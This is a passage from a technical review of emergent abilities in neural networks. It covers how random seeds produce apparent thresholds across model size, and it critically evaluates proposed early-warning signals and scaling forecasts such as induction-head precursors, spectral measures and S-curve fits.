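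A second precursor is an ability that appears early when someone supplies the missing attention pattern. A model still in training has no later checkpoint to take the pattern from, so the tester has to specify it, for example by raising the attention scores of the relevant words. Success would show that the rest of the mechanism works. But if the answer is a word in the prompt, directing attention to it may supply the answer. A sensible control is to direct the same heads to a wrong word. If the model then confidently outputs that word, it can copy whatever it attends to but lacks the ability to choose the right word.

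On this account, a small model that fails may have finished training before its plateau ended. If supplying the attention pattern produces the ability, then longer training, more heads or text with more repetition could be enough, although the theory doesn't predict how much of each the model would need. Training on artificial sequences first may also help. When Baherwani and colleagues did this with 160-million-parameter models, the models tended to complete repeated words earlier in their later training on text, though the result is tentative because it comes from only four seeds. If supplying the attention pattern changes nothing, the model lacks more than attention, and the length of the attention plateau can't predict when the ability will appear.

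## Random seeds and jumps across model size

How long a plateau lasts depends partly on the seed. In the Pythia runs of Baherwani and colleagues, larger models learned each ability earlier on average and failed less often. Together, these effects can make an abrupt change during training look like a jump across model sizes.

### From learning times to success rates

Suppose developers train every model for 100,000 steps, and each model acquires some ability suddenly, at a step that depends on its seed. Suppose also that doubling the number of parameters halves the median learning time, and that learning times at any one size follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two.

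| Parameters | Median learning time (steps) | Runs that succeed within 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 800,000 | 0.1% |
| 20 million | 400,000 | 2% |
| 40 million | 200,000 | 16% |
| 80 million | 100,000 | 50% |
| 160 million | 50,000 | 84% |
| 320 million | 25,000 | 98% |
| 640 million | 12,500 | 99.9% |

The success rate rises smoothly with model size, but someone who trains one model of each size sees only whether each model succeeds. In about 80% of such series, every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds, which looks like a sharp threshold. The threshold's position depends partly on chance, falling between 40 and 80 million parameters in about a third of all series and between 80 and 160 million in another third. It also depends on the training budget, since with 200,000 steps the 40-million-parameter models would succeed half the time.

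*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) shows how much the success rate can depend on training settings. A recurrent network with 78,000 parameters had to recall which value had followed a given key in a noisy sequence. Runs ended either near 3% accuracy or above 90%. With the original settings, 3 of 16 seeds succeeded within 2,000 steps. When the learning rate fell more slowly, 11 of the same 16 succeeded by then, and 13 did by step 4,000. A simple decoder could recover about 52% of the key-value pairs from the memory of the failed runs, so they had learned something. This was one tiny model on one task, but it shows that a failed run may only need more training.

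A larger network may learn sooner because it starts with more candidates for a useful feature. If each hidden unit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lucky start, a network with 100 units has a 10% chance of having at least one lucky unit. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 units and 99% with 5,000. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) found this kind of benefit in two-layer networks that learned sparse parities from a fixed training set. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed less data and fewer steps.

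Width doesn't always help. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 270 small Transformers that could apply several rules to unfamiliar inputs. The number of attention heads had no significant effect on accuracy, but depth did. All 28 models that reached 90% accuracy had two or three layers.

Success rates can also rise smoothly while individual runs improve abruptly when the amount of training data is varied. Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, trained Transformers with about 27,000 parameters to output the parity of the first bit of a string, then of the first two bits, and so on. For strings with 12 outputs, the share of successful runs fitted a smooth S-shaped curve that passed 50% at about 1,100 training examples, though individual runs could improve abruptly. The curve did not get steeper for longer strings, and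 its rise was widest at 20 outputs, the longest length fully tested. If string length counts as the size of the system, this looks like a crossover rather than a phase transition. Some runs later lost the ability and then regained it, so a test at the end of training can miss a success.

### Averaging successes and failures

Let π be the share of runs that succeed, S their average score and F the average score of the failed runs. The average over all runs is then

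M = πS + (1 − π)F.

In the next example, failed runs score zero and successful runs of the same size score about the same.

| Relative model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average of successful runs | Average of all runs | Most common score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% | 18% | 0% |
| 8 | 45% | 70% | 31.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 60% | 80% | 48% | about 80% |
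| 32 | 80% | 90% | 72% | about 90% |

Between sizes 8 and 16, the most common score jumps by about 80 points while the average rises by 16.5. Of that rise, 10.5 points come from more runs succeeding and 6 from the successful runs getting better. A developer with one run per size will probably see scores close to those in the last column. The average is smoother, but no model of size 8 scores near its average of 31.5%.

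### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured such distributions by training small Transformers from scratch on counting, with 250 seeds per model size, and addition, with 200. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes every number from the first to the second. Training sequences were up to 30 long, and test sequences were 60 long. In the addition task, the model writes the answer backwards, with hints that show which digits belong together. It was trained on lengths up to 35 and tested at length 40.

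The researchers varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained every model until it converged on sequences of the training lengths. A failed run had therefore usually learned the task, but in a form that didn't extend to longer sequences, and more training of the same kind might not have helped. In Aquino-Michaels, by contrast, many failed runs only needed more time or a better learning rate.

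At many sizes, the test scores formed a high cluster and a low one. To see how this affects scaling curves, Zhao and colleagues connected the results for each seed number across sizes. On counting, seed 93 produced a sudden jump and seed 205 a nearly straight line, although the data and training settings were the same. They chose these two as the most extreme of the 250, so the pair doesn't show how common either shape is. The same seed number also produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws.

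On addition, the most common accuracy across runs jumped at a certain model size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of runs above 20% accuracy also rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs, except between two and three layers.

Larger models were not always more likely to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks on the counting task, average accuracy fell before it rose again. Average accuracy among runs that scored above 50% improved throughout, so the dip occurred because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A developer who trained one model per size could mistake this lower success rate for a loss of ability in larger models.

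### Why a continuous loss matters

Exact-match scoring could exaggerate small differences between seeds. By the product law, two models that get each token right with probability 0.90 and 0.99 would score 1.5% and 67% on 40-token answers, although their per-token losses differ by only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues therefore took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test set:

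error = average over sequences of maxᵢ Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on token i. This score has no cutoff, since a slight change in the model's probabilities changes it only slightly. They used the worst token because errors are rare within a long answer, and an average over all tokens would hide them.

Even without a cutoff, runs of the same model size still formed clusters, with many doing either much better or much worse on their weakest token. This counts against the measurement objection, which attributes the jump to a cutoff applied to gradual improvement. If that were the whole explanation, models of the same size would usually form a single group once the cutoff was removed. The group of failed runs was more spread out on counting than on addition, but still visible.

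Plotting probability can also create clusters, because its S-shaped curve can push a single broad spread of runs towards 0 and 1. This objection applies to Zhao and colleagues' plots of the lowest probability on any token. It applies less to the worst-token loss, because loss keeps growing as the correct token becomes less probable. The loss is therefore stronger evidence, although it also squeezes all the good runs together near zero.

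### Minimum capacity and the apparent threshold

Zhao and colleagues distinguish the minimum capacity, the size at which success first becomes possible, from the apparent threshold, the size at which the most common score jumps. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. The apparent threshold came at a larger size. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably see only the apparent threshold and conclude that smaller models couldn't learn the task.

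Minimum capacity depends on depth as well as the number of parameters. On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width tested were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but none generalised to the longer sequences.

The minimum is hard to locate exactly. Even if none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so success at that size may be rare rather than impossible. An appendix also lists two-layer addition models among those with the clearest clusters, which conflicts with a minimum of three layers.

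Results from a grammar experiment are more mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces an ungrammatical question. They trained models with 80 random seeds per condition and tested them on sentences where the two rules give different questions.

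With three layers, most models scored around 70% and a few reached 100%. Increasing the number of layers to six made the models more consistent, and most scored 100%, but some consistently followed the wrong rule and scored zero. In one comparison, the average score also jumped from near zero to about 80% when sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training data. Success rates in these experiments therefore often changed gradually, but not always.

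### Reinitialised Qwen models

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They gave new random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training all parameters on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge exam with four options per question. They report 80 reinitialised models per condition, although an appendix gives 20 for a comparison of mixtures using the larger model.

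With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

| MMLU share of training data | Result across seeds |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | Most near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

At a share of 10%, the 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or above. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models trained for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two. The two clusters in the smaller models also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001), but the loss on ordinary training text had only one cluster.

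Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model near 0% isn't producing valid answers. The gap between the clusters is therefore mainly about answer format. Models in the upper cluster have learned to reply with one of the option letters, but only those clearly above 25% have shown any knowledge of the subjects. The experiment kept most of the pretrained weights, which all the seeds shared, so it measures how reliably a model relearns to use what its lower layers already contain. That may differ from how reliably a new model acquires an ability.

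Other evidence confirms that answer format can be a separate source of difficulty. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on standard MMLU, barely above guessing. The average was 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the option letters, so the models could identify some correct answers by text that they couldn't yet identify by letter.

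In a separate run of a 13-billion-parameter model, both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer on the standard format jumped at around 800 billion tokens. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites SmolLM2, a small model that began to beat chance on the same format only after 6 trillion tokens. This fits the idea that larger models learn sooner, but the two models had different training data, and each figure comes from a single run.

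### Does the pattern hold for large models trained from scratch?

Nobody has yet established whether random seeds explain jumps across model size. Madaan and colleagues' ten models are the closest test at 7 billion parameters, but their training ended well before the point where the 13-billion-parameter model jumped. Even if each of the ten had a 25% chance of early success, all of them would fail about 6% of the time.

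Ordinary benchmark scores show little sign of two clusters. In Madaan and colleagues' models, the standard deviation across seeds was below one percentage point on all but the two smallest of 13 benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found similar stability across ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in the loss.

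But an average over many questions can hide all-or-nothing learning. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and each seed independently has a 50% chance of learning to answer each one. The total score would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of only about 1.6 percentage points. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared individual answers and found that agreement between seeds was only about halfway between chance and perfect. This is compatible with different runs learning different things, although models that give two options nearly equal probability would also disagree often.

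*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy differed greatly among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the order of the data fixed. A large spread alone doesn't imply that the results form two clusters, and eight runs are too few to show whether they do. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used single runs for its main experiments because of the cost, and three seeds to check its most important comparison. Three failures in three runs would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

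### Looking for rare successes

On this account, the precursor is that models well below the apparent threshold occasionally succeed completely. If a share π of runs succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. The table gives the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95%.

| Share of runs that succeed | Runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
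| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If one run in ten succeeds, a developer therefore needs 29 runs. This can be feasible when the models are small. Training 29 models with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data would use about 29% as much compute as one full-sized run. With the full amount of data, they would use nearly three times as much. The developer should retest any apparent success on new questions, because the best of 29 runs may have scored well on the first test by chance.

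One success shows that the ability is possible at that size, but forecasting also requires knowing how quickly successes become more common as size increases. In the first table of this section, extrapolating from the rates of 2% at 20 million parameters and 16% at 40 million would correctly give 50% at 80 million. Real estimates are much less precise. Five successes in 29 runs are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 8% to 35%. Even if the developer knew how fast the rate rises with size, the estimated size at which it reaches 50% would range from about 53 to 108 million parameters.

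The small runs also need suitable training settings. In Aquino-Michaels's experiment, a developer using the original learning-rate schedule would have estimated a success rate of 19% instead of 69%. And if the success rate can fall as model size increases, as it did on counting, a developer who measures it at two sizes may infer the wrong trend.

When no run of a small model succeeds, the model may be too small to learn the task, or success may be too rare to show up in the number of runs tested. Testing several small sizes helps, since a success at any of them shows that the task doesn't require the full-sized model. The forecast for a large model is still a probability. If 84% of runs at the planned size would succeed, a developer who trains only one model has about a one-in-six chance that it will lack the ability.

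## Attempts to forecast a transition from early signals

Developers can monitor a large training run for signs that an ability is about to appear. Most evidence for such signs is retrospective. A search through old checkpoints will usually find an apparent early sign, because many measurements change during training and some will change early by chance.

In a fair test, researchers choose the signal and its alarm threshold before the test runs begin. They report the lead time between the alarm and the ability's arrival, and how often the alarm goes off in runs where the ability never arrives. Measuring false alarms requires such runs, but many studies include only successful ones. The signal should also give more warning than a simple baseline, such as the training loss or the usual arrival time in earlier runs with the same settings.

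Forecasts within one training run use a network's early checkpoints to predict its later behaviour, while forecasts across model size use finished small models to predict what a larger one will do. Liu and colleagues predicted learning curves for held-out composite tasks from other tasks' scores at the same checkpoint, so their predictions are neither type.

### Predicting when induction heads form

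The most careful test within single runs is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe. It forecasts the emergence of an induction head by tracking the previous-token head that the induction head relies on, which sits in an earlier layer. The method signals a coming transition when the previous-token head's score, roughly the share of its attention on the preceding token, reaches 0.10. The paper counts the ability as present once the model's advantage on repeated sequences reaches 2 nats (the unit of the loss) at two consecutive evaluations.

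Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language with frequent repetition, changing only the random seed. The models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order of the alarms across models nearly matched the order in which they acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, gave the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the transition as it happened.

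A forecast window 300 steps wide, set using half of the runs, contained the arrival in all 15 of the others. A forecast based only on the earlier arrival times would have needed a window of about 1,750 steps. The signal narrows the window to about a sixth of that width, but only after most of the wait is over.

Howe then registered the rule publicly and applied it to new settings, including some control runs in which induction heads could not form.

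| Test | Arrivals inside the window | Median lead (steps) | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original settings, held-out seeds | 15 of 15 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

The 975-step lead between the alarm and the arrival depended on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the lead about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to arrival, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed lead with a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, which contained all five arrivals at a new learning rate.

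Under the new rule, an alarm at step 5,000 gives a window from 5,550 to 6,800, which is four times as wide as the original window and not much narrower than the spread between seeds. The rule is most useful when the developer has no earlier runs to consult.

The false-alarm rate was low partly because the control runs were easy to reject. They had no repetition, and the previous-token head never formed in them. Howe then built a language in which attending to the previous token helps even without repetition, and there the alarm went off in all ten control runs. Requiring a small gain on repeated sequences at the same time removed these false alarms, and the combined rule still gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in that language. However, zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

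Public language models show the same order of events. In Pythia, the previous-token score was 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when the advantage on repeated sequences was only 0.02 nats. That advantage was 9.7 nats by the next checkpoint Howe examined. OLMo-2 had the previous-token head at 1 billion tokens but not yet the ability. These checkpoints are too far apart to test a forecast of timing, and each setting has only one run.

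Howe's result is strong evidence that researchers can forecast one well-understood ability in small networks. The forecast requires knowing which circuit forms first, and nobody knows that for most abilities.

### Spectral signals and grokking

Spectral indicators would avoid this requirement. Howe tested one on 466 grokking runs, in which earlier interventions had changed the time to generalisation by a factor of up to about 100. The indicator initially appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed its preregistered confirmation, giving false alarms on new runs that had learned the wrong structure. It had mostly been detecting which intervention a run had received.

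A forecaster that combined several measurements did better on held-out runs with familiar training settings. It predicted the transition a median of 10,400 steps ahead and raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, its lead time fell sharply. The interventions had changed the same measurements that suppressed false alarms.

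Hennick and Corlouer propose spectral warning signs based on an analogue of heat capacity, a quantity that often peaks at phase transitions in physics. They examined four kinds of transition, but Howe notes that they report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with a baseline. The indicators may track transitions well, but without those results it is unclear how useful they would be for forecasting them.

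Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, report lead times for a signal based on spectral entropy. This measures how evenly a network's internal vectors vary across directions, from 0 (all variation in one direction) to 1 (equal variation in all). In ten runs on modular arithmetic, spectral entropy fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before the network generalised. Preventing this fall delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, so the signal probably reflects something that matters for generalisation.

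The fall in entropy is less convincing as a forecast. The threshold differed on another task, so a developer would need earlier runs to set it. A formula for the remaining time had an average error of 4.1%, but its 95% interval extended 6,000 steps either way. Entropy also fell in simpler networks that had no attention and never generalised, so it would have given false alarms.

Another signal is the difference in the weights when two training batches are applied in the opposite order. If there is a difference, the loss surface is curved. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) found that this difference rose before generalisation in all 15 successful runs on a bracket-counting task and in 11 of 12 successful runs on SCAN, a task that involves translating commands into actions. A spectral measure also gave early warning on bracket counting, but on SCAN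 it changed only after generalisation.

Xu also fitted a power law in which the lead grows faster than the time to generalisation. This can't hold indefinitely, because the lead can't exceed the time to generalisation, and the formula already fails for the slowest SCAN run, giving a lead of about 140,000 steps when the run took only about 115,000. At slow learning rates, the warning came with 90% to 97% of the time to generalisation remaining, so without a reliable formula it would be little help in predicting when generalisation would occur.

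### Predicting the time before training starts

For induction heads, the training settings alone can give a rough forecast. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text with different batch sizes and context lengths. They found that the number of training steps before induction heads start to form is approximately

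U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. With 128 sequences, it gives about 1,300. The larger batch reaches the transition in fewer steps but uses more text to get there.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and three seeds at each of six settings gave similar times. Adding the number of parameters didn't significantly improve the prediction for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This may be specific to induction heads, since larger Pythia models were, on average, earlier to learn the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues tested.

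Predictions can be off by a sizeable amount even when the correlation is high across settings that differ this much. Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula puts the start at about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at 2.1 billion. The two studies define the start differently, but a developer relying on the formula would probably have looked too early.

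Aoyama and colleagues also tested whether induction heads would form at all by training 60 models on text with controlled repetition, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same continuation followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often the first token recurred. In their fitted model, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. A forecast based on these two properties needs no checkpoints, but unlike Howe's method, it can't predict differences between seeds.

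### When a system should slow down first

Researchers in ecology and climate science look for a more general warning sign called critical slowing down. *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals* explains that the forces that return a system to its resting state weaken as it approaches many kinds of tipping point, so the system takes longer to recover from disturbances.

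In the simplest case, a disturbance x shrinks according to dx/dt = −λx, where λ measures the strength of the restoring force, and the recovery time is 1/λ. If random noise keeps disturbing the system, the variance of x is proportional to 1/λ, and the correlation between its values one unit of time apart is e^(−λ). As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer could detect both changes without knowing what the system is made of.

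Fluctuations can warn of a transition only if a stable state loses its stability gradually, and slowly enough for the fluctuations to reveal the change. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that the strength of such signals in nonbiological systems depends partly on the speed of the transition. A training run is a difficult case because the weights are always moving, and a scheduled change in the learning rate can also alter their fluctuations.

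Many plateaus are not stable states, so there is no loss of stability to detect. In the model with two small weights, the network starts near a saddle, which is unstable from the first step. A better warning there is movement away from the saddle, such as a rising share of attention on the relevant positions while the loss is flat.

Noise can also push a system over a barrier while its current state is still stable. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* notes that this can lead to missed alarms. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes, based mainly on linear networks, that such an escape causes grokking. In this theory, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the barrier stays the same, a run that has waited 10,000 steps is no closer to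 escaping than one that has just begun, so researchers could estimate the average wait but not predict when an individual run will escape.

The barrier-crossing theory predicts that smaller batches, which make training noisier, will bring the transition sooner. But Howe found that smaller batches delay induction heads, as did Aoyama and colleagues. The theory may still explain some cases of grokking, but it is a poor general model of sudden learning.

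### A bifurcation that comes too early

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) offers a theory of when a network's internal vectors first divide into clusters that could represent concepts. Yang looks for a bifurcation, a point where a stable state becomes unstable and new states branch off from it. To find it, Yang attaches a probe that fits a model with several clusters to the vectors without affecting the network's training. The probe's precision, β, is high when the model assumes tight clusters.

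Suppose all the cluster centres start at the same point, and let λ now be the variance of the vectors in the direction where they vary most. The force holding the centres together in that direction is proportional to 1 − βλ. It falls to zero when the precision β reaches the critical value β_c = 1/λ, and above that value the centres move apart. The proposed warning signal is the ratio β/β_c, which can be computed without labelled data.

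Yang tested the ratio on 15 grokking runs, three seeds for each of five settings. It passed 1 between steps 34 and 60 in every run. At the standard setting, the network generalised thousands of steps later, around step 8,900. In the three control runs, which had no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), the ratio passed 1 at about step 36 but the network did not generalise within 50,000 steps, so the ratio alone would have given a false alarm in all three.

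The crossing also does not indicate when generalisation will occur. It came at nearly the same step at different strengths of weight decay, while the time to generalisation ranged from 8,900 to 147,000 steps. Yang combines the ratio with a formula in which this time is proportional to the strength of weight decay raised to the power −1.23, but the timing forecast then comes from the formula. Yang describes the formula's errors as about 10% or less, although one reported error is 26%. Yang also chose the starting precision, so the crossing step partly depends on how the probe was set up.

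The evidence for lead time in other settings is weaker still. Yang trained an image model called DINO under five conditions, with one seed each. Removing one training safeguard made the ratio differ noticeably from the normal run at epoch 2, while the accuracy of the clusters did not do so until epoch 10. Yang chose both thresholds after seeing the results. With smaller batches, the ratio also differed at epoch 2, but that model reached 70% accuracy, compared with 55% for the normal one. Yang acknowledges that measuring detection times would take more seeds.

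Better evidence supports a result about sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding interpretable features in a network. Yang trained them on the activity of a fixed Pythia model and measured each feature's purity, meaning how consistently it responded to one part of speech. The features in the top tenth after 5% of training ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth and 0.22 expected by chance. Three seeds gave similar results. Early purity therefore predicts which autoencoder features will be easy to interpret, but the language model was already trained, so the result is not evidence about when a model gains an ability.

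In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for warning signs in the text a model generates. They trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, using five random seeds. Between about epochs 230 and 250, the average length of correct words began to jump from 1.5 characters towards 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked, and the spacing of correct words became more regular, while the loss curve stayed smooth.

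The transition shows up clearly in these measures, but they all change together, so none gives a clear warning. Hong and Hong suggest that a temporary rise in errors might signal an approaching improvement. To test this, they would need to set a fixed threshold for the rise and apply it to new runs, including some in which no improvement follows. Their evidence comes from one network design and one small body of text.

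### Forecasts from small models to large ones

Forecasts across model size usually predict benchmark scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes two-stage methods that first predict a larger model's loss and then convert it into accuracy. "Model ladders" do this with a series of small models trained for the purpose. The second stage is weaker, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes forecasts of task performance as substantially noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

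Forecasts can be fairly accurate on average. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate accuracy curves. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But the mean error can be low even if the forecasts fail on the few tasks where accuracy jumps.

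*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) looks for a precursor by separating a benchmark's questions by difficulty. As models grow, performance on hard questions first falls and then rises, while performance on easy questions rises, falls and then rises again. At first these changes cancel out and the overall score stays flat. The score starts to climb when the easy questions begin their final improvement. Results split by difficulty can therefore give warning of the climb while the overall score is still flat.

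*Phase-Transitional Scaling* proposes that certain abilities follow an S-curve with two parameters, a threshold and a sharpness. Its abstract reports that the S-curve did better in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities, and that its predictions outside the fitted range were four times as accurate as those of power laws. A power law is an easy baseline to beat, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The abstract also reports that the complexity of the data explains 89% of the variation in thresholds, but it doesn't give the number of models behind these figures. If each ability contributes one threshold, the 89% figure is based on 12 points.

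The abstract connects the S-curve to percolation, noise-driven barrier crossing and a theory from statistical physics. These mechanisms predict different precursors, and a good fit can't establish which one produced the curve. The table compares a standard S-curve with two processes described earlier. One is the share of runs that succeed when each run learns abruptly at a time that depends on its seed. The other is exact-match accuracy when token probabilities improve smoothly.

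| Relative model size | Standard S-curve | Abrupt learning, averaged over seeds | Smooth improvement, exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/4 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 85% | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 97% | 98% | 94% |
| 8 | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The three columns never differ by more than about four percentage points. On a test with 200 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is 3.5 points. To tell the processes apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as the two clusters of runs that Zhao and colleagues found by training many seeds. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* also reports that curves from different architectures nearly coincide after rescaling. Most S-shaped curves will nearly coincide, whatever their cause, if each is shifted and stretched by its own fitted threshold and sharpness.

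The table also shows why an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from small models. Models an eighth and a quarter of the size at which scores reach about 50% would answer only a handful of questions correctly on a 200-question test, and so few correct answers would barely constrain the estimate of the threshold.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) looks for a transition in how abilities relate to each other. It mainly compares scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether models choose sensible continuations, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether they avoid common falsehoods. Across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, models that scored higher on HellaSwag tended to score lower on TruthfulQA (correlation −0.989). Amin argues that the two scores improve together above a critical size, which he estimates at 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia.

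The Pythia data are a weak test of the claimed reversal. Only two of the eight models are larger than 3.5 billion parameters, which leaves a single comparison between neighbouring sizes above the threshold. The 95% interval for the critical size, 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, extends beyond the largest model in the family. Amin measures the local relationship by dividing the change in one score by the change in the other, which magnifies noise when the changes are small.

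Amin also reports that the negative correlation becomes positive when both scores are divided by the model's width, and interprets this as evidence of a bottleneck at the output. But dividing both scores by a growing number can produce this result by itself. Suppose one score rises from 30 to 60 and the other falls from 25 to 20 while the width grows from 1 unit to 10. After division, the first falls from 30 to 6 and the second from 25 to 2, so they move together. Amin acknowledges this risk and offers separate measurements of the output layer as support for the bottleneck interpretation.

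The wider comparison covers 63 models from 16 families, and most families change from a negative to a positive relationship. This makes the pattern more credible than the Pythia result alone would. However, the estimated critical size ranges from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, and the Falcon estimate comes from three models. A developer could not use these figures to predict where the change would occur in a new model family. Amin's equation for benchmark scores, fitted to Pythia, predicted the scores of three existing Llama-2 models with an average error of 5.6%. Unlike Howe's forecasts for induction heads, it has not been tested with predictions made before the training runs.
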